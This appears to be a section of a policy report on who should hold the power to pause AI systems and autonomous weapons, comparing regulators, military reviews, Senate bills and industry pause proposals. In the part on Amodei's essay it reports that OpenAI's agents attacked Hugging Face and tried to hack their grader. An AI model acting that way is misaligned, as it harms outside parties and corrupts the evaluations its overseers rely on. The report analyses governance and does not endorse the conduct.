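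On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The programmed fallback for a side impact was to pull over, so the car dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

The DMV said that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and misleading information from Cruise. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm found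 no proof that they meant to deceive the DMV. In a separate federal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine.

Whichever account of the meeting is right, the DMV took 22 days to use a power that takes effect immediately. A city with driverless shuttles could avoid a similar delay by requiring the operator to hand over the complete log and video within a day of any injury.

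The suspension covered driverless testing as well as the passenger service, so it restricted some development, though Cruise could still test with a driver in the car. The DMV set no end date and required Cruise to convince it that the cars were safe. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

### What AI law allows

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over AI of any law discussed here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to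 comply.

National authorities have similar powers over "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but they will have little to enforce until the duties for such systems apply. The EU's "digital omnibus" package moves the start of those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Here is how the civil powers compare:

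| Power | Holder | Trigger | What it stops | Speed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground an aircraft type | FAA | An unsafe condition | Flights | Immediate once ordered | The FAA approves a fix |
| Suspend a driverless permit | California DMV | Unreasonable risk or misleading safety information | Driverless testing and service | Immediate once ordered | The DMV accepts the company's changes |
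| Restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | Availability in the EU | No fixed deadline | The company complies or makes binding commitments |
| Withdraw a high-risk system | National authority in the EU | An evaluation that finds a breach or a risk | Sale and use in that country | The company normally has at most 15 working days | The company corrects the system |

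The Commission's power over models depends on a company offering them in the EU. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess risks from development, and the Commission could demand better safeguards. But the Commission has no express power to halt a training run, and a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rules. The Act exempts systems built solely for military purposes.

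California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. The largest AI developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and report on new models before releasing them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers.

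California's SB 53 does not let any state official order a halt. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A published promise to pause therefore has some legal force, but a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

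The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find a problem that persuades a company to stop, but a company that continued would break only the agreement, not the law.

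### Reviews of autonomous weapons

Armed forces can stop a weapon by refusing to approve it or by suspending its use after something goes wrong. For example, after an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan on 29 November 2023, killing eight people, the US military grounded its Ospreys a week later for three months.

For autonomous weapons, the main US rule on approval is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last substantially revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a guide to AI provisions in the annual defence bill, set out who must approve an autonomous weapon:

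1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman again.

The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It can be enough for a commander to assess the area and decide to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets, without a person approving every shot.

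The first review lets these officials refuse a system before anyone has built it, which civil regulators mostly cannot do. However, Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time of the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive does not cover early research, prototypes or field experiments. Developers can therefore do a lot of work before they need permission.

Several kinds of system don't need the senior reviews:

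- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks on equipment such as missiles and drones;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

The directive also leaves out mines, unarmed platforms, cyber tools and anything that isn't a weapon system.

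The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide. But a defensive system can misidentify its target. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review in cases of "urgent military need". Under a provision in the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected, and they recommend closing this gap.

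Outsiders can't tell how often the reviews have stopped a weapon. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that no part of the department had triggered the full process under the original 2012 directive before work began on the 2023 version. One reason could be that few weapons qualified. Another could be that some Pentagon leaders, as Lawfare reports, saw the directive as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. The 2023 revision was meant to clear up that confusion, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed since.

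Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems of such weapons. The directive is also only a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it. The reviews and exemptions described here are from the 2023 version.

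### The 2026 strategy and the case for speed

The order to revise the directive followed a broader AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The strategy called for adoption at "wartime speed" and aimed to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Basumallik and colleagues quote its reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

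The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing and certification. The board can't waive the law that requires operational testing of major weapons programs before full production. But the military buys a lot of AI software through smaller projects, where more of the testing rules come from internal policy.

One argument for speed is that opponents won't wait. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples is a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before it releases decoys. Three officials could review the interceptor's design in advance, but there would be no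 time to deliberate over each shot.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and soldiers without a defence against drones remain in danger while they wait for approval. Under Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and the services can't repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.

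This memo puts the burden on the person who wants to stop, whereas OpenAI's August rule put it on the teams that wanted to resume work, which first had to meet the new requirements. The military's rule is reasonable when the threat is known and another service has already tested the same equipment for the same use. It is much harder to defend for a new system, because an official may have no evidence of danger until someone tests it.

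An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a new counter-drone system would save one soldier a month, so a six-month test would cost six lives. The test has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise make the system shoot down a friendly helicopter with 20 people on board. On average, the test saves

0.1 × 20 = 2 lives,

so the army should field the system now. But if it installs the same software at 100 bases, the fault might bring down five helicopters before anyone corrected it. The test would then save ten lives on average. (The delay would cost more too, if the other bases were under attack.) The army could avoid most of the problem by fielding the system at the base in greatest danger while the test continues. Hegseth's memo allows something similar, because officials can give interim or time-limited approval if early testing indicates a low or manageable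 risk.

The scale of the Pentagon's planned spending makes such faults more important. It asked to increase the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

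### The case for testing

A learned component that works in one place may fail in another, often without signaling uncertainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly in Germany or Russia because the landscape differs. An enemy can make the problem worse by jamming signals or feeding the system false data. The group accepts that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or events move too fast for people. But in those conditions nobody can correct a mistake, so the military has to find the faults beforehand.

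Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran who served in Iraq, similarly warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed revision of the directive could endanger US troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He also asked what would limit the risk if the Pentagon shortened testing.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six of the 10 project officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled three of its 10 positions.

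Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because monitoring is the usual justification for testing less beforehand. If the military fields a system early and then doesn't monitor it, a commander will have no reason to stop it until it has done visible harm.

The argument for speed is strong for a jammer that protects a base from drones, because the threat is immediate and a false alarm does limited damage. It is weak for software that picks targets in a city, where a mistake would mostly harm civilians.

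### Software that recommends a target

That kind of software may not need a senior review. The Maven Smart System, which the US military has used in the war with Iran, analyses drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets, and people decide what to do about them. It can therefore influence many strikes without being a weapon system, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from the senior reviews, because a human selects the target.

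The laws of war still apply to every strike that uses such software, and a program that follows MIL-STD-882E still needs someone to accept the risk. But the software doesn't need approval from the directive's senior reviewers, and it gets no equivalent of the second review before commanders start to rely on it.

The exemption assumes that the person who approves a strike is an effective check. This becomes less true as the software gets faster. Suppose ten analysts have eight hours each, or 4,800 minutes in all, to check a day's recommendations. Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations are wrong. (All these figures are illustrative.)

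| Recommendations per day | Time for each | Errors the analysts catch | Wrong targets approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 minutes | 80% | 0.8 |
| 800 | 6 minutes | 30% | 28 |

The number of targets rises tenfold and the number of mistakes 35-fold, although the software is as accurate as before. The directive's definitions would treat both cases the same, because a human selects every target. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that AI has sped up target production in Iran and that there have been targeting errors. It says it is unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess the software's recommendations properly.

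The group proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a missile is about to hit a friendly ship, but not to find out whether a building that was a barracks last year is now a school.

Almost any software can inform a strike, including a map or a weather forecast, and senior officials can't review all of it. The directive could require their review only for software that names or ranks specific targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again.

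A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its model. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during the Iran campaign, while the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions in its contract. Anthropic sued the administration in March 2026. A contract gives a supplier some influence before delivery, but it is a poor substitute for a review by people who can see how the whole targeting process works.

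### What the Senate bills would change

Several senators proposed laws on military AI in 2026. None of the bills described here is law, and those that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. They differ most on target-recommendation software:

- Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* covers it explicitly.
- Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* might cover it.
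- Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would leave out most of it.

| | Gillibrand | Coons and Reed | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | One official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman | The under secretary for research and engineering | Three officials jointly, as in the directive |
| When | Before operational deployment | Before development and before fielding | Before development and before fielding |
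| How long approval lasts | Three years for autonomous weapons that Congress approves individually | Three years | Until a material change |
| Systems already in use | A named person must be able to pause them | Need a new review if they have no current approval | Must stop if they don't comply |

Gillibrand's bill lists AI "used in support of lethal targeting decisions" as a high-consequence application. Before approving one, the official would have to ensure that the department had tested it realistically, recorded its known failure modes and prepared a fallback. An accountable person or a chain of command would need the "authority and practical ability" to pause it. Formal authority alone would not be enough, because an officer without working controls couldn't stop the system.

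A bill that Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would require the Pentagon to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a category of such applications, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because notice is required only for the first deployment in a category, a second targeting program might not require it. The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee.

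The bill is stricter about autonomous weapons. It would ban them apart from listed exceptions, most of them defensive, and Congress would have to pass a resolution naming any other system before the military could field it. This would give elected representatives a veto, though they may not have the staff to examine the technical case for a system. Approval could also be slow in a war.

Coons and Reed's bill would apply the directive's two-stage review to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. That phrase sounds broad enough to include Maven, but the bill doesn't define it, and it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Government lawyers could use that exemption to leave out nearly all targeting software.

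The bill would also reduce the number of people who must agree. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out both reviews, consulting the vice chairman only on the second. That under secretary also runs the department's technology development, the sort of conflict the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to remove. But approvals would expire after three years, so someone would have to re-examine old weapons, including those the directive had exempted.

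Another clause would let the military use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Comparing safety and reliability is sensible, since human supervision doesn't always make a system safer. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally can't block executive action without passing a law, so a court might not uphold a committee's objection.

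Schiff's bill keeps three senior reviewers and has the strongest rule for weapons already in service. About a year after the bill became law, the Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of any covered system that it couldn't certify. Yet the bill also calls for regular reports on non-compliant systems, including the justification for their "continued fielding". Congress would need to clarify whether such systems could stay in use.

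The bill would also remove the exemption for some defensive weapons when they cover densely populated areas, so they would need review where a misidentified target could do the most harm. But it leaves out systems that aren't weapons. A system whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets would not need advance review, though it would still need testing if it counted as part of a weapon. The bill does little about software like Maven, despite a definition that mentions systems that "recommend" targets.

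Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* is a simpler proposal that would ban the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, carry out domestic mass surveillance or kill without human involvement. Bans like these are easier to understand than a review process, but an analyst who approved 800 recommendations a day would probably meet the requirement for human involvement.

The annual defence bill is more likely to become law than any of these. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved rules in the summer. Basumallik and colleagues describe them as much more detailed than the House version, which mainly gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires the Pentagon to identify who can authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force. The House passed its bill on 22 July, according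 to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but eight days earlier the Senate had failed to open debate on its version. The Senate committee's text doesn't directly address the directive's waiver, so even if it became law, the Pentagon and Congress could disagree about whether the deputy secretary may still skip the reviews.

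## Who should hold the authority to pause

Company leaders can stop a training run, but they have money at stake in continuing it. Regulators have less at stake, but hardly any of them have power over training. Anyone who proposes to close this gap has to say who should get the power, and there are six things to ask about each candidate:

- Knowledge: can they recognise a dangerous system and examine the evidence for themselves?
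- Independence: would they lose money or standing by stopping it?
- Speed: can they act before the harm happens?
- Legitimacy: do the people exposed to the risk have a say in who holds the power?
- Accountability: must they explain their decisions, and can somebody remove them for a bad one, including a failure to stop?
- Enforcement: does the system actually stop when they give the order?

Ghanem cites an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, that divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. For someone reviewing AI training, these would roughly mean using their own tests, choosing what to examine, and having a budget that the developer can't cut. But Ghanem points out that two organisations could meet all these conditions and still share blind spots if both rely on the same AI model.

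Enforcing a pause is partly a technical question. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congressman Ted Lieu asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he would certify that the company could turn off its models and agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced that July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

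### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Strongest point | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives | They know the system and can cut off its computers | A pause costs them revenue |
| Safety officer inside the company | Sees problems early | The company controls their pay and career |
| Outside evaluators | No share in the profits | Usually can only report what they find |
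| National regulator | Legal power, subject to the courts | Often learns about a problem late |
| Military commander | Can stop a weapon at once | Under pressure to complete the mission |
| Legislature | Voters choose it | Slow |
| International body | Could bind rivals in several countries | Depends on governments to enforce its orders |

None of the candidates does well on all six tests, and legitimacy and speed are especially hard to combine. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature can still decide in advance what should trigger a stop and leave individual cases to someone who can act faster.

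A military commander has no share in a supplier's profits but has other reasons to keep a system running. A faulty air-defence system may shoot down a friendly aircraft, but if the commander switches it off, the next attack may kill soldiers. The commander needs the power to switch it off because nobody else will be there in time. Someone outside the chain of command should probably decide when it is fit to return to service.

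### Choosing a voting rule

A company or regulator could give the power to a panel instead of one person. Suppose five people review each training run. Each misses a real hazard 30% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe run 5% of the time, and they judge independently. (These figures are illustrative.) If any one of them may stop the run, a hazard gets through only when all five miss it:

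0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

A safe run continues only if nobody raises a false alarm, so the rule halts

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23% of safe runs.

If all five must agree to stop, a hazard gets through unless every one of them notices it:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%.

The rules in between look like this:

| Votes needed to stop | Hazards that get through | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 23% |
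| 2 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 47% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.00003% |

Whether pausing a run should take one vote or two depends on how much harm a missed hazard does compared with a needless stop. Suppose a company starts 100 runs a year and five of them are hazardous. Lowering the requirement from two votes to one would catch one more hazard about every seven years and halt about 19 more safe runs every year, or roughly 136 needless stops for each extra hazard caught. If a stop lasts a day and the hazard could shut down a country's hospitals, the needless stops do little harm by comparison. If every stop lasts six months, no company or sensible regulator would accept that many.

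The figures for the one-vote rule are also far too good for a real panel, because the reviewers' mistakes will be correlated. They read the same documents, may use the same tools, and may answer to the same boss. Suppose 20% of hazards are of a kind that nobody on the panel would recognise. If each reviewer still misses 30% of all hazards, each must miss 12.5% of the others. The share that gets past the one-vote rule is then

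0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ = about 20%,

which is more than 80 times the earlier figure, although no individual reviewer has become worse. In the extreme case, where all five always agree, every voting rule gives the same result as a single reviewer, with 30% of hazards missed and 5% of safe runs halted. Five more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help with the 20%. One person who works from different evidence might.

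Reviewers may also hesitate to vote for a pause under this rule, because a single vote will halt a very expensive run. They would then miss more than 30% of hazards. Even if reviewers didn't hesitate and judged independently, OpenAI's three-person veto over training runs would let 2.7% of hazards through at a 30% miss rate.

### Stopping, staying stopped and starting again

Since a stop that costs a day needs much weaker grounds than one that costs six months, different people can hold the two powers. Permission to resume can sit with someone else again:

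| Power | Who might hold it | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for up to 72 hours | Any reviewer, operator or evaluator | The person who stops the work records a specific concern |
| Pause until stated conditions are met | A regulator, or a panel that needs two votes | The regulator or panel shows a credible route to serious harm |
| Allow work to resume | A separate body with no stake in the project | The developer shows that it has met the conditions |

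Nobody should have to prove danger before a short stop, because the proof may be inside the system they want to stop. If any one of the five reviewers could order a 72-hour halt, the company above would lose about 64 days a year to false alarms, spread over 100 runs. A company that punishes honest false alarms would save some of those days, but its reviewers would also stop reporting real problems. (For a shuttle or an aircraft, the "stop" has to be a safe fallback and not simply an off switch.)

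The short stop should expire unless the regulator or panel confirms it. Otherwise one stubborn reviewer could end a project by renewing the stop every three days. To confirm it, the regulator could reasonably be required to describe a specific causal scenario, of the kind a hazard analysis produces, that the existing safeguards wouldn't block. If it only had to show that a disaster was possible, it could stop any project, but it could almost never prove that one was likely, because there are no past cases to count.

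To resume, the burden should move to the developer, who knows most about the system and gains most from restarting it. But no developer can prove that a system is safe in every respect, so a pause with that condition would never end. The conditions have to be specific, and whoever orders the pause should set them at the start. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that does this for several companies at once:

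1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the model meets safety thresholds that everyone knew beforehand.

The body that ordered a long pause may not be the best judge of when to end it. People will blame its officials for an accident if they lift the pause too early, but hardly anyone will blame them if the pause delays a medicine by a year. A separate body would find it easier to admit that the pause was a mistake, though it would need time to learn about the system.

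### The proposals of 2026

The June proposal came from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* describes how AI already speeds up AI research, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code that the company merges. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic asked for the world to have the option to slow down or pause, and wrote that it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) overstates this request by describing the document as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates," but it left all three open.

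In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises US stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later they would have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis doesn't say how it would decide on a slowdown or end one.

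Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. One of his reasons was the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that graded them. A more capable swarm with similar faults, he wrote, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
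- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have knowledge that outsiders usually lack. But their job, as he describes it, is to verify, report and help assess, so somebody else would still have to give the order to stop. In practice, they also see less than he promised. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have not given them full employee-like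 access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. The law would give government the authority to block models that fail independent safety tests (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). It would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before each powerful new model could help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend this period, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

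A waiting period has a big advantage over a panel of reviewers because it doesn't require anyone to notice a hazard first, but it helps only if someone uses the time well.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

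Here is how the proposals answer Anthropic's three questions:

| Proposal | What starts the stop | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Other leading developers stop too | Left open | Left open |
| Hassabis, July | A failed test, or serious danger | A passed test; left open for a slowdown | The standards body |
| Amodei, November | Completion of a powerful new model | 60 to 90 days pass without an extension | A qualified agency |
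| Sanders and Casar | The bill becomes law | The new body has rules and reviews in place | A new federal department |

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could last much longer or shorter than they intend. An administration that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the new department without staff, and one that liked AI could end it early by publishing weak rules within weeks.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to any system that approves models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so approval would amount to "safety-washing". If they are right, every candidate fails the knowledge test, and a general ban looks better than a panel. But a ban also needs somebody to measure models. The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence as matching or exceeding human performance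 across a broad range of tasks, which some current models arguably do. When they introduced the bill, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. An official would still have to decide when a model met that definition, preferably before the developer finished training it.

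### Are the companies protecting themselves?

Executives who ask for regulation may want rules that suit them. Fudan University notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June document. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else.

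A motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall short of the frontier. A more useful test is what a company does when a proposal would reduce its own control. Charlie Bullock of LawAI is scathing about Anthropic's record on this. He says it has supported just one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so the answer should be clear within a year or so.

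Hassabis's standards body might not pass the same test, because most of its money would come from the companies it reviews. A compulsory levy, fixed by law, would make it more financially independent.

### Antitrust law

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause by the companies this way. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

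The companies could defend a pause on safety grounds, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the court called this argument a frontal assault on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers may still advise against pausing, because it could mean years in court and triple damages if the company loses.

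Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. This is a good reason to give the power to government, whatever the companies' motives. Appeals for voluntary pauses also have a poor record. In 2023 an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

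### China and hidden training

Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports that he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of that. A 90-day halt would use up a quarter to a half, though his waiting period would use up less, since people and older models could continue the work. A country can tolerate a few delays of this length but not an indefinite series, unless its rival slows down too.

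Neither government has shown much interest in a joint slowdown. President Trump dismissed the executives' calls in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. Amodei does want tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so the accusation has some basis. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, and Chinese companies seem unlikely to submit to an American one. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of a joint pause, but an international body would need such a channel before it could do anything else.

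thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. The answer would show what the disagreement is about. Someone who says yes is mainly worried about cheating, and better inspection could change their mind. Someone who says no thinks that the benefits are worth the risk even without a race.

Cheating could undermine a pause. Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the equipment has many other uses, and that whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead. Earlier arms-control inspections took decades to develop. But inspectors could deter some hidden runs without catching them all. If, for illustration, they had a 10% chance of noticing a run each month, they would have a 47% chance of discovering a six-month run. That might be enough to deter an executive who faces 20 years in prison, but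 probably not a government that expects a decisive advantage.

### The price of delay

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A pause that delayed these cures would also harm people, even though nobody can identify them.

Suppose new AI systems would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and a six-month pause delays them all by six months. The pause then costs 500,000 lives. If the danger is a disaster that would kill a billion people, the pause is worth it only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than

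500,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.05 percentage points.

A pause doesn't automatically produce this small reduction. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls current models a gold mine for such research, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who orders a long pause should therefore say what researchers will do with it. A pause also sacrifices less if existing models stay in use. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities never advance beyond their June level. By June, one of its models had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks.

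### A kill switch in government hands

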